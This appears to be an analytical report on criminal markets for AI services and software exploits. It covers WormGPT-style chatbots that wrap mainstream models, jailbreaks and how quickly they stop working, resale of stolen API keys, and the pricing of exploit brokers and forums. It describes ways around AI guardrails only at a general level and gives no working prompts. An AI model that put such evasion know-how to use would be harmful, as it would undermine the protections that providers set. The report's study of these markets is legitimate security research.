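The cases weaken the prediction but don't refute it. Most of the largest thefts involved people or groups with earlier experience, and Talos found that skill made a large difference. But the prediction needs to allow that the people who gain first may be those who already know a criminal trade and have a way to get paid, even if they can't program. This revised version would be wrong if programmers with no criminal experience made money from agents before established spammers and fraudsters who can't code.

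## Is a criminal market for AI services forming?

Someone who knows a criminal trade but can't program might pay a supplier to set up a coding agent. Booters and Zeus reached unskilled customers this way, so the history of crime services predicts that sellers will package coding agents too. By late 2026 criminals were doing a busy trade in AI, but the best-documented part was cheap or stolen access to the products everyone else uses.

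### WormGPT and its rivals

Sellers began with criminal chatbots, AI products advertised for crime that are often mainstream models behind a new interface. The best known, WormGPT, went on sale in July 2023 for €109 a month. Its seller said it could produce malware, phishing emails and scam websites, but closed it within months and blamed media pressure.

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, up to October 2023. They found 25 adverts for 14 criminal AI services. They also found 198 free chatbots of the same kind on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot. They identified only eight underlying models, several of them from OpenAI, across these 212 products.

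The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, paying for seven and getting two as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never got access. Two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT received $28,325 in 84 payments between July and September 2023. Those payments came from at most 84 customers, some of whom may also have received nothing.

Lin and colleagues tested the products' quality with 31 malicious requests, each made three times. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT often produced code that compiled and got past antivirus scanners. WolfGPT wrote readable phishing emails that passed a spam filter. Most products did badly at phishing websites. These tests were fairly easy to pass, because a program can compile without doing what its user wanted, and scanners often miss new code. Some services also produced basic exploits. The products used models from 2023,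 so we can infer little from the results about what a criminal chatbot could do now.

### What forum members thought of them

In conversations from early 2025, Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products mentioned in 50 threads, but only six were mentioned more than twice. WormGPT was mentioned most, 13 times, though it had closed well over a year earlier. One user called FraudGPT and WormGPT scams, and said the original WormGPT had been a middleman between ChatGPT and the customer. Some products looked unfinished, or vanished after a few months for lack of sales or interest.

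Hughes and colleagues found that interest in criminal chatbots had been falling since early 2024. People mostly asked for free access and rarely described doing anything useful with it. In 2024, people claiming to have developed one widely reported chatbot wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They added that anyone could do as well or better with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests that its guardrails should block. They were complaining about press coverage, so they had a reason to play down their product, but experienced forum members had already said the same.

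From late 2024, jailbreaks for mainstream models usually stopped working within days. Many forum members turned to open-weight models, where older jailbreaks keep working because the model never changes. Those models were slower and much less capable. If these members had stayed with mainstream models, a trade in jailbreaks could have formed like the one in crypters, where customers pay for constant updates.

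Sellers still use the WormGPT name, but current versions share no code with the original and are often thin layers over commercial models such as Grok, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that Kriminal.ai, a chatbot with five price tiers and a website that anyone can find on Google, also resells Grok. New brands are still appearing. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that a seller was offering subscriptions to a chatbot called Luciferus on a hacking forum in September 2026.

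### Cheap access to ordinary models

Jailbroken and stolen AI services make up most of what criminals advertise, according to research by the security firm Halcyon described in *Infosecurity Europe* (Muncaster, 2026). *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that some sellers steal their access. Malware on a victim's computer collects login sessions and API keys, which are codes that let a program use a company's model and charge the use to an account. Okta, the identity company where Kirk works, examined data from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of valid sessions for AI and other technology companies, but only dozens of valid API keys. The owner of a stolen key gets the bill, which for one software architect came to $25,000.

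Other sellers open large numbers of accounts to collect free trial credits, then route their customers' requests through those accounts. A service called Poison Claude used $100 credits from Amazon's cloud business to offer Anthropic's models cheaply. Kirk reports discounts of 70% to 90% across this trade. He thinks some of the users are probably in China and can't get the American models directly, so many customers may simply want a cheap coding assistant.

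Criminals also trade stolen AI accounts wholesale. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* describes an automated service on exploit.in that buys stolen Claude sessions from other criminals. It pays $35 for a top-tier account with at least half its usage allowance left, and 50 cents for a basic account that is nearly used up. Its operator presumably expects to resell what it buys, so the offer to buy is better evidence of demand than an ordinary advert.

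| Offer | Advertised price | Official price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen ChatGPT account | From $0.10 | Not given | Muncaster |
| Google AI Ultra account (2025) | $80 | $250 a month | Dupont and colleagues |
| CheapAI, which passes requests to mainstream models | 65% off | Varies by model | Trellix |
| MessiahGPT, a criminal chatbot | From $8 a month | None | Trellix |
| APEX-AI, a criminal assistant for hacking and coding | $100 a month | None | Trellix |

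These prices are hard to compare, because a stolen account may stop working the next day. Lin and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. They called criminal chatbots a cheap alternative to malware because a subscription cost no more than $199 a month and a computer worm cost $399, but the worm was a finished program and a subscriber would still have to try to make one.

### Help with using an agent

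Unskilled buyers need more than access, and some will pay for help. In 2025 one forum member offered $120 an hour, with escrow, to anyone who could recommend and set up an AI for illegal questions. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that established recruiters on the forums have also been advertising for people who write instructions for AI models. This resembles the setup business that grew up around Zeus.

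There is less evidence of a trade in ready-made instructions for agents. Hughes and colleagues report heavy demand for AI "skills" in 2026, but the word can mean a person's ability or a file of instructions that an agent loads, and they don't say which. Sophos found experienced users sharing such material with other members. Downloading it is risky because criminals have also published more than 800 fake skills and agent add-ons that install malware.

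That figure comes from research by the security firm Bitsight, reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). Bitsight also found MONST3R-AI, the product that comes closest to a packaged agent. It is an autonomous hacking tool with a control panel, on sale on a restricted forum. The buyer supplies stolen API keys from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, a spending limit and a list of targets, and the seller runs no model.

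The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 systems. Bitsight could not verify this number, and a finding may be only a possible weakness. Pogorelec gives no price or number of customers. The buyer also has to get keys separately, so the tool, like an exploit kit, is useless on its own.

APEX-AI's seller is unusually frank about who can use the product. The advert tells buyers who expect a finished virus from a single request to look elsewhere, and warns that serious work takes skill with AI. If the seller is right, an unskilled customer would pay $100 a month for something they couldn't use well.

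### Adverts, sales and use

The security firm Halcyon found 38 posts mentioning AI crime tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, a rise of more than 3,800%. Another firm, Flashpoint, had already seen illicit discussion of AI rise by 1,500% between November and December, according to Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity*. Bitsight measured a rise of only 45% from February to August 2026, and mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7% over the same period.

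The firms watched different sites and counted different things, and from a base of 38 posts, even a small increase is a large percentage rise. One seller who reposts an advert every day can also inflate a count. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the forums that Bitsight followed, but this does not mean that ransomware itself fell by half.

Such counts measure supply at most, and sometimes they don't measure even that. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 adverts that Lin and colleagues had found were still online, but only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked.

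Payment records would be better evidence of sales, as they were for WormGPT. Renewals would be better still, because someone who pays for a second month probably found the first useful. Evidence of use has to come from the service itself, through seized servers, leaks or mistakes. Poison Claude's operators, for example, accidentally exposed data showing nearly 900 active users. The free malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones, though a use may reflect only curiosity.

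The largest customer figure, over 19,000 users, is also the most doubtful. It comes from what someone said was the database of wormgpt.ai, posted in February 2026 with payment data and subscription records. Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that the operators had not confirmed the leak, but the sample looked consistent with real records. If the leak is real, many people signed up, but they may not have received a working product. SOCRadar found no verifiable link between the site and the original WormGPT, and thinks such sites either offer jailbroken versions of existing models or are scams.

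The prediction has done poorly so far. Nobody has shown that criminal chatbots or MONST3R-AI have steady, paying customers. Poison Claude had plenty of users, but it sold them an ordinary model at a discount. Experienced criminals can also do without a seller. Check Point Research found several criminal operations in spring 2026 that used the commercial version of Claude Code for weeks at a time. This evidence better fits the simpler forecast that criminals do what other programmers do.

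### Why it is hard to make money reselling a model

A booter's owner rents servers and sometimes loses them, but can move to another hosting company. The owner also sets the price and has no legitimate competitors, since no legitimate company will sell attacks. Someone who resells Claude, by contrast, depends on Anthropic, which can change the model or its price, close the accounts, and sell directly to the same customers.

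This puts a limit on what the reseller can charge. Suppose some amount of AI use costs *P* from the official supplier. A buyer will pay a reseller at most:

*P* + *h* − *r*

Here *h* is how much the buyer values the reseller's extras, such as fewer refusals, anonymity or help with setup, and *r* is how much the buyer expects to lose to fraud and sudden cut-offs. If the reseller's own cost is *c*, the most he can earn is *P* + *h* − *r* − *c*. A reseller who pays the official price, *P*, can earn at most *h* − *r*, so he makes money only if buyers value his extras at more than they expect to lose.

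If *P* is $100, *h* is $20 and *r* is $30 (all invented numbers), the buyer will pay up to $90, so a reseller who pays full price loses at least $10. A reseller who gets the same use from stolen keys for $15 can earn up to $75, or up to $55 if he offers no extras. This may be why criminals sell so much stolen access. ReliaQuest gives a related reason, that building an effective hacking AI is expensive, difficult and still unreliable.

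But other thieves can get keys cheaply too, and competition between them pushes prices down. A reseller called CloseRouter offered GLM, an open-weight model, for $0.053 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), 95% below the official $1.12. Discounts this large probably mean both that sellers' costs are tiny and that buyers don't trust the sellers. The official supplier can also unintentionally cut a reseller's earnings by lowering its own price. If it halved its price to $50, the most that the thief in the example could earn would drop from $75 to $25.

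Sellers who rely on trial credits have to keep finding new ones. If Poison Claude's 900 users each consumed $50 of AI a month at official prices, its operators would need 450 new $100 credits every month. At an 80% discount, they would take in $9,000 a month and have to cover the cost of creating the accounts from that. Amazon could end the business by changing its trial credit offer.

Resellers' services are therefore likely to be short-lived. Of the five services that had stopped working by March 2024, three failed because OpenAI had retired the models they used. OpenAI retired those models for all its customers and wasn't targeting criminals.

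Sellers who expect to last only a short time also have more reason to commit fraud. A seller with a 90% chance of surviving each month can expect about ten months of income, but one with a 50% chance can expect only two. The second seller loses much less by taking a year's subscription in advance and disappearing. Buyers who realize this will raise their estimate of *r*, which lowers what they will pay an honest seller.

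No AI company can cut off a seller who runs an open-weight model on rented servers. Bitsight found that mentions of such models rose sharply in 2026. But customers can download the same model, so the seller has to charge for convenience or for something he has added. If the models get better and easier to run, the convenience will be worth less.

Sellers who use AI in their own products don't have this problem. Trellix followed a crypter on exploit.in whose seller advertises AI-driven variation in each disguised file. Over five weeks, the thread included updates, a public review and a dispute over support, and the seller reportedly turned away files that the crypter couldn't handle. His customers want a file that antivirus software misses, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell. They don't need to know how to use an agent, or even whether the seller really uses one.

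## Who buys and sells exploits, and on what terms?

Exploits stop working after a while, as crypters do, but the most expensive ones sell for millions of dollars. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the maker doesn't know of or hasn't yet patched. A known-flaw exploit uses a public flaw, so it works only on systems whose owners haven't installed the patch. People who find flaws or write exploits can offer them to software makers, brokers or criminals. A coding agent that writes exploits saves criminals little money if they weren't buying exploits before.

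| | Bug bounties | Exploit brokers | Underground forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Software makers, or firms that pass the flaw on to them | Firms that resell mainly to governments | Other criminals |
| Prices | Often hundreds or thousands of dollars, with a maximum of $2 million at Apple | $50,000 to $7 million on one broker's list | $100 to $8,000 for known flaws in 2010–2017; $900 to $80,000 asked for claimed zero-days in 2026 |
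| Exclusivity | Ends when the maker fixes the flaw | Usually expected but hard to check | Sometimes on offer at a higher price |
| Payment | After the buyer confirms the flaw | Part after a test, the rest in instalments | One payment, often through escrow, or rent |
| Who loses if the exploit stops working | Nobody, because that is the purpose | Both sides | The buyer of a single exploit, or the owner of a rented kit |

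### Bounties end the secret, and brokers pay to keep it

A software maker that pays a bug bounty wants the exploit to stop working. The finder describes the flaw and the maker fixes it. The finder's main risk is that someone else reports the flaw first.

Some bounties come from third parties. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company TrendAI, buys flaws from independent researchers and passes them to the makers of the affected products. It has no fixed price list, but the prizes at its Pwn2Own hacking contests give some idea of how it values flaws. According to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, the prizes ranged from $3,000 to $25,000 for a home router in 2024 and reached $250,000 for a phone in 2023.

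Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offers $50,000 for a home router exploit and $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone that needs no click from the victim. TrendAI estimates that brokers pay 20 to 40 times as much as the Zero Day Initiative for phone exploits. It explains that a broker's customers get a secret they can use in attacks, while a researcher who sells to the Zero Day Initiative gets public credit and an assurance that the finding will be used ethically.

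The multiple is exaggerated, though, because contest prizes are not ordinary purchase prices. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in 2025, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026), so Crowdfense offers roughly three times what Apple does. The difference is still large, but a researcher might well turn it down to avoid wondering who will use the exploit.

### What a broker's contract looks like

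Brokers' price lists are advertisements that show only what a broker might pay for a perfect product. The Russian broker Operation Zero has offered up to $20 million for tools to break into phones and $4 million for exploits of the messaging app Telegram, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A criminal case against one of Operation Zero's suppliers gives better evidence of actual terms. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a company that makes exploits only for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to Operation Zero under the name "John Taylor". Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* describes the written contracts. The first was for about $240,000, and one in December 2023 promised $2 million, in line with a reward Operation Zero had advertised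 publicly.

Operation Zero generally made the first payment after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. A June 2025 contract with Williams split $500,000 into a first payment of $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each. If a patch had broken the exploit just after the first payment, Williams would have missed out on the remaining $200,000, and Operation Zero would have paid $300,000 for an exploit that no longer worked. In another deal, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

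These terms were probably not unusual. Ellis reports that Maor Shwartz, a former broker, described paying sellers part of the price after about two weeks of testing and the rest over three to six months. Shwartz's firm took a commission of 15% to 17%.

Williams's contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, and he received at least $1.3 million. Ellis divides the $1.3 million by eight to get a real price of about $162,000 per exploit, and contrasts this with the advertised $20 million. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the contracts promised an average of over $500,000 for each of the eight, and Williams was selling components, which may have been only parts of a working attack.

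Exclusivity was hard to enforce. Trenchant's customers had paid for tools that nobody else was supposed to have. The company had Williams himself oversee its internal inquiry into the leak. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but he kept selling.

In February 2026 a court in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He admitted that his actions had cost his employer $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. On the same day the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, these were the first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. One of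 the five, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of the Trickbot cybercrime gang, so the trade with governments may not be entirely separate from ordinary crime.

Some governments pay contractors to break into accounts instead of buying exploits themselves. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, according to a US indictment cited by Ellis. Because its customers paid per account, they didn't have to worry about whether an exploit kept working.

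### How long a zero-day stays secret

A broker's customer pays for the time an exploit stays usable as well as for the access it gives. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart examined about 200 zero-day flaws and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. CyberScoop reports that other people had found 0.87% of the flaws in a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. A steady 5.7% a year would give about 56% after 14 years, so the one-year figure can't be used on its own to project longer periods.

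If these rates still held, a broker who made the last payment after three months would face less than a 1% chance that someone else had found the flaw by then. Instalments would mainly protect the broker against other problems, such as a routine software update that breaks the exploit.

But the rates come from one private collection that ended in 2016, and the researchers could count only rediscoveries that became public. If two governments had secretly held the same flaw, the overlap would not have been counted. Ellis thinks the old lifespans almost certainly overstate how long an exploit would last in 2026. d'Antoine, who writes from inside the exploit industry, makes a similar argument in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026). She calls an exploit a "half-day" if its flaw is still secret but is in software that AI models search so heavily that buyers should expect the exploit to be short-lived.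 She gives no new estimate of the average lifespan, so it is much clearer that lifespans are getting shorter than by how much.

### Underground adverts in 2026

Explaining an exploit in detail to a buyer gives it away, but a buyer who learns too little may pay for something worthless. Brokers deal with this through tests and staged payments. Criminals rely more on escrow and reputation, which help the buyer if the exploit never worked but not if a patch breaks it a week after the sale.

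The Russian security firm BI.ZONE examined underground adverts for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the adverts and WordPress for 15%, mostly through third-party add-ons (Antipov, 2026, *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*). Some deals closed in under six hours. Nobody independently confirmed that the exploits worked, and only a quarter of the adverts claimed that they worked on current versions of the software, which a seller with a real zero-day would have good reason to mention.

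Of the flaws offered for sale, 77% were never publicly described, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). This may mean that buyers kept good exploits secret for months, or that many of the flaws didn't exist.

Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) describes a forum advert from April 2026 for what the seller claimed was a complete way into current iPhones. The price was $17,000 for exclusive use or $900 to $3,000 for a shared copy. Crowdfense offers at least $2.5 million for a comparable attack through Apple's Safari browser, even if the victim has to click once. Someone who really had this exploit would be giving up more than 99% of its value by selling it for $17,000. The seller might have been unable to approach a broker, or might have stolen the exploit, but fraud seems more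 likely.

At the prices in the same advert, the seller would need six customers at $3,000, or 19 at $900, to earn more than he would from one exclusive sale, and every extra customer makes it more likely that Apple notices the attacks. Some sellers ask for more. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) describes one who wanted $80,000 for a claimed zero-day in Joomla, a program for running websites.

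### A Russian-language market for known flaws

The most careful study of underground exploit prices, Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), covers known flaws. Allodi followed one Russian-language market, which he called RuMarket to hide its real name, from July 2010 to April 2017. He found 89 exploits (about 13 a year) for 57 flaws, sold by 22 sellers in 38 packages.

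Administrators admitted people who could show they had been active on related Russian forums, and Allodi spent about six months building a believable identity. Most sellers used escrow, and the administrators punished cheats. They also banned the sale of public exploits, and blocked someone who asked $3,000 for a Windows exploit because the code was already public or soon would be.

Sellers could therefore charge only for working code that buyers couldn't get for free. They usually gave the flaw's number in a public catalogue, so buyers could look up the flaw and check that it roughly matched the seller's description. Checking a zero-day is much harder. In a random sample of 19 adverts, Allodi found only one for a zero-day, and no sign that anyone had bought it.

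The median price of a standalone package, which usually contained a single exploit, was $3,000. Older exploits cost less. In Allodi's model, doubling an exploit's age cut the price by about 60% for Java but only 5% for Microsoft products, though the Java figure is based on just five exploits. The difference makes sense if people took longer to patch Microsoft software.

Half the standalone exploits appeared within 75 days of the flaw's publication. That delay was shrinking by about 30% a year, so the 2017 figure is probably out of date. Allodi also compared RuMarket with official bounties and found that criminals paid similar or higher prices. That comparison is out of date too, because most of Google's rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser were then $1,000 or less.

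To link the market to attacks, Allodi checked which exploits the antivirus company Symantec had reported in widespread use. Symantec had reported 66 of the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year. Doubling a package's price roughly halved the odds that Symantec had reported the exploit, and doubling the number of replies to the advert slightly more than doubled those odds. For example, if the odds were six to one (an 86% chance), doubling the price would reduce them to three to one (75%).

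This is useful evidence that cheap, popular exploits were used in more attacks. It doesn't prove that low prices caused the attacks, because criminals may have discussed an exploit more once they saw it working. Only 12 exploits had no reported widespread use, so a few different cases could have changed the result substantially. Symantec's data mostly covered mass attacks on ordinary Windows computers, so it probably wouldn't have included an exploit that a spy used on a single target.

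### The rise and decline of exploit kits

Most criminals who used exploits in the early 2010s could rent an exploit kit instead of buying an exploit outright. The kit was a web server loaded with exploits for browsers and their plug-ins. The customer supplied malware and sent visitors to the server, often from hacked websites. The kit then tried its exploits on each visitor's computer and installed the malware if one worked.

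Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, called this "exploit-as-a-service" because the customer could leave the exploiting to someone else. They found 32 families of malware spreading through such downloads. One kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29% of the malicious web addresses in their data, according to co-author Rossow's summary, *Paper on Exploit-as-a-Service at CCS 2012*.

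On RuMarket, the median kit rented for $400 and contained seven exploits. Renting a kit cost less than buying a standalone exploit, partly because many customers shared each kit. Kit owners also had to replace exploits that stopped working, whereas the buyer of a single exploit bore that risk. But heavy use of a shared kit draws attention. By January 2013, Blackhole's author was buying custom exploits for a more expensive second kit available to far fewer people, according to Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013).

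Exploit kits depended on plug-ins that nearly everyone had and that browsers ran automatically. In 2013 the major browsers began to block plug-ins, and a Java update made the default settings stricter. New Java exploits on RuMarket then fell sharply. Adobe Flash became the main target. It had more than a billion installations, according to Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016), but Adobe stopped supporting it at the end of 2020.

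The most plausible reason kits declined is that these plug-ins disappeared, but the evidence is mostly that the two happened at around the same time. Allodi found that exploits for all the major software makers had peaked in RuMarket's early years, so part of the fall in Java exploits might have happened anyway. If the explanation is right, a change to a few widely used products did lasting damage to the service, even though its owners could easily have kept writing code.

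Criminals still use exploit kits. One called Coruna contained advanced exploits for iPhones, and criminals used it to steal cryptocurrency. Nobody has established how they got it, but the researchers who analysed it suspected a market in second-hand zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Criminals may therefore get some expensive exploits after governments have finished with them, at prices that are not publicly listed.

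### How often intruders need to buy an exploit

In Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, exploiting software flaws was the most common way attackers got in for the first time in 19 years. The report covers November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Exploits accounted for 31% of cases, up from 20% the year before, while stolen passwords fell to 13% (Security Point Break, 2026). Part of that fall came from a change in how Verizon sorted cases.

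Google's incident responders at Mandiant found a similar share for 2025. In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), exploits were the most common way in, at 32%, followed by phone calls that tricked someone into giving access, at 11%. Deceptive emails accounted for 6%.

The share of break-ins that use exploits varies widely with the victims studied. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant attributed 6% of break-ins to cloud systems to exploits, 16% to stolen passwords, and 38% to deception by phone or email. Cisco Talos (2026) found that phishing was the most common way in during the first quarter of 2026, at over a third of the cases where it could identify the entry method. In BI.ZONE's cases, the share of attacks that used flaws fell in 2025 and then began to grow again, according to CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026). Verizon's share rose in the period when BI.ZONE's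 fell.

These shares combine zero-days with known flaws. The law firm Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes Verizon's 31% as attacks on known flaws, but the other two accounts describe it as exploitation of flaws in general. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, according to a headline in SecurityWeek. We can't convert that count into a share of break-ins, because attackers may use a single zero-day to break into hundreds of companies or just one.

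The shares also don't show how many of the exploits were bought. Attackers can write their own or use free code for known flaws, so purchased exploits probably account for well under a third of break-ins. Some purchases may be hidden, though. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common way in, at 30%, was an earlier break-in, often by an access broker, who may have used an exploit that the ransomware group never saw.

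Access is also a cheap substitute for an exploit. It mostly costs between $100 and $10,000 per company, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies* (2026). At $1,000 each, a criminal could buy access to 100 companies for the $100,000 that Crowdfense offers for a Fortinet firewall exploit. A group should match Crowdfense's price only if it could break into more than 100 companies before Fortinet's customers installed a patch, and could then handle that many victims. At the same $1,000 access price, a $3,000 exploit for a known flaw would pay for itself after three break-ins.

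## How do exploit markets differ from legitimate software supply chains?

A company that needs common software, such as code for handling dates, can often download it for free and add it to its product. Someone who needs an exploit has to find a seller, judge the seller's claims and hope that other customers don't use the exploit too much. These differences affect how far a tool can spread, but only some of them apply to coding agents, because criminals mostly use the same agents as everyone else.

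### From a public repository to a finished product

A software supply chain consists of the developers, components, repositories and update systems through which legitimate software reaches its users. Suppose an online shop handles dates with an open-source component, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Its maintainers keep the code in a repository, which records every change. When a set of changes is ready, they publish it in a registry under a version number such as 2.4.1. PyPI, the main registry for the programming language Python, holds nearly 640,000 components, and anyone can upload one, according to *CHASE* (2026). npm is the equivalent registry for JavaScript.

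The publishing system can attach a signed record of the repository the release came from. The shop's programmer adds the component's name and version to a dependency list, and a program called a package manager downloads the component and any others it needs.

Months later, someone finds a flaw and, ideally, tells the maintainers privately. The maintainers fix it in version 2.4.2 and publish a security notice that names the affected versions. The shop checks the notice against its dependency list, changes the version number, tests its site and puts the update online. The same fix can protect every shop that uses the component and installs the update.

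A signature doesn't prove that a component is safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious release that stole cloud passwords and carried a valid record of its origin.

### The two routes compared

Exploits differ from open-source components on at least seven points:

| | Open-source component | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
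| Proof of quality before sale | Anyone can read and test the code | The seller reveals little, and the buyer tests it late or relies on escrow |
| Identity of the seller | Usually a public account with a visible history | A forum name, or a known broker who hides the finder |
| Enforcement of promises | Few promises, but users can switch or repair the code themselves | Instalments and contracts with brokers, deposits and bans on forums |
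| Maintenance | New versions for everyone, often from volunteers | A replacement or refund for a limited time, if anything |
| Reuse of components | Open and very common | Secret, and a shared part can expose several customers |
| Disclosure of faults | A public notice helps users | A public notice helps the victims and ruins the product |
| Liability | Licences usually reject it, though a company that sells the finished product may owe its customers something | Brokers' contracts may cover it, but a forum seller mainly risks a deposit and a reputation |

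The buyer's risk is a more important difference than the seller's promises. Open-source maintainers often promise no more than criminals do, and sometimes less. But a company that downloads a free component risks little by trying it, while someone who pays $3,000 for an exploit can lose the whole sum.

### Why good exploits are hard to sell

In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007) describes trying to sell two exploits to legitimate buyers, one with some success and the other with none. The buyer wants proof that the exploit works. A demonstration on the seller's computer could be rigged, while one on the buyer's computer lets the buyer record the attack and copy it.

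Even describing a flaw can reveal too much. If the seller mentions that it affects every version since 3.21a, the buyer can look at what changed in that version and perhaps find the flaw without paying. Miller suggested an awkward solution in which the two sides would meet in person. The buyer would install the software on the seller's computer from his own discs, and the seller would attack it over a cable and then take the computer home.

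Buyers who can't inspect the goods also drive away honest sellers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this using bad used cars, known as "lemons", and shows how a market can collapse even though every item is worth more to the buyers than to its owner. The example below is Akerlof's, with exploits in place of cars and invented prices.

Suppose sellers value their exploits at between $0 and $20,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each exploit 50% more than its seller does. Only the sellers know how good each exploit is. At a price of $10,000, sellers keep the exploits they value above that. Those still for sale are worth an average of $5,000 to sellers and $7,500 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, sellers withdraw more of the good exploits, and the average value to buyers falls to $5,625. The price keeps falling in this way until nobody trades.

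The result depends on how much more buyers value the goods than sellers do. At a price *p*, the exploits on offer are worth *p*/2 on average to their sellers. If buyers value them *k* times as much, an average exploit is worth *kp*/2 to a buyer, which covers the price only if *k* is at least 2. Many exploits may meet this condition, since a finder who doesn't want to attack anyone has little use for one. But anyone can advertise an exploit that doesn't exist. If nine adverts in ten are fake, a buyer who picks at random breaks even only if a real exploit is worth ten times its price.

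In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio applied Akerlof's theory of markets where sellers know more about quality than buyers to chat channels where criminals traded stolen cards and accounts. In one exchange they cite, someone valued 40,000 accounts, nominally worth $10 million, at less than $500. They argue that cheats impose a tax on every deal, which criminals avoid by working repeatedly with partners they know. Buyers of criminal software face an extra risk because some phishing kits also secretly send the stolen passwords to the kit's author.

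Their argument fits open chat channels better than markets with escrow and reviews. Strangers made hundreds of thousands of sales to each other on the anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, so these safeguards evidently do some good.

### Guarantors, reputations and repeat business

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among the usual remedies for doubts about quality. Criminals have versions of all three, such as the crypter sellers' free replacements, reputations and deposits. Jeannot and colleagues describe how the guarantor who runs the escrow on exploit.in also settles disputes. One seller offered the first three jobs free to members with good reputations.

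Free samples work better for crypters than for exploits. A crypter seller loses little by disguising one file for free and gets a review in return, but a free sample of an exploit is the product itself. Closed markets can vet their members instead, as the Russian-language market that Allodi studied did.

A good reputation can also help the police. *Risky Business?* (van de Laarschot and van Wegberg, 2021) examined 1,733 sellers on Hansa Market, an anonymous market that Dutch police seized. Some sellers used the same encryption key on several markets, which let them carry their reputation between them but also let investigators connect their accounts. At least 10% of all the sellers moved their earnings straight to mainstream Bitcoin exchanges, which may know their customers' names.

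The police may be running a criminal market. In 2017 Dutch officers secretly ran the darknet market Hansa for a month and turned off the encryption of private messages. Supervision by the authorities makes a marketplace safer for legitimate buyers, but not for criminals.

Commercial exploit buyers can use written contracts. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) draws on leaked emails from the Italian surveillance software company of that name. The company's contract with the broker Netragard included a warranty, an indemnity clause, and smaller payments if a patch came early. It also barred Hacking Team from poaching Netragard's exploit developers, whose names the broker did not have to reveal.

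The parties also had ordinary commercial disagreements. Hacking Team found that an exploit for Adobe Reader did not work on Windows 8.1, and Netragard pointed out that the specification had never included support for that version. The developer offered to add it for another $30,000. Such details are hard to standardize. Mark Dowd, an exploit developer, said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that vulnerabilities are "not like burgers", because their value depends on the customer's mission.

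Exploit buyers and sellers relied on repeat business at least as much as on contracts. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, let Hacking Team test his first exploit for three days without him present, although the company could have copied it. When a patch broke his third exploit within a month of the sale, he replaced it for free. But even with trust and a contract, a seller still knows the flaw after selling it, and Miller points out that a buyer would have great difficulty proving that the seller had sold the same flaw to someone else.

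### Ten buyers use up an exploit ten times faster

Suppose each use of an exploit carries a 2% chance that someone notices it and the software's maker fixes the flaw. The exploit will last 50 uses on average (1/0.02). One buyer who uses it five times a month can expect it to last ten months. Ten equally active buyers together use it 50 times a month, so it lasts about one month and each of them gets about five uses.

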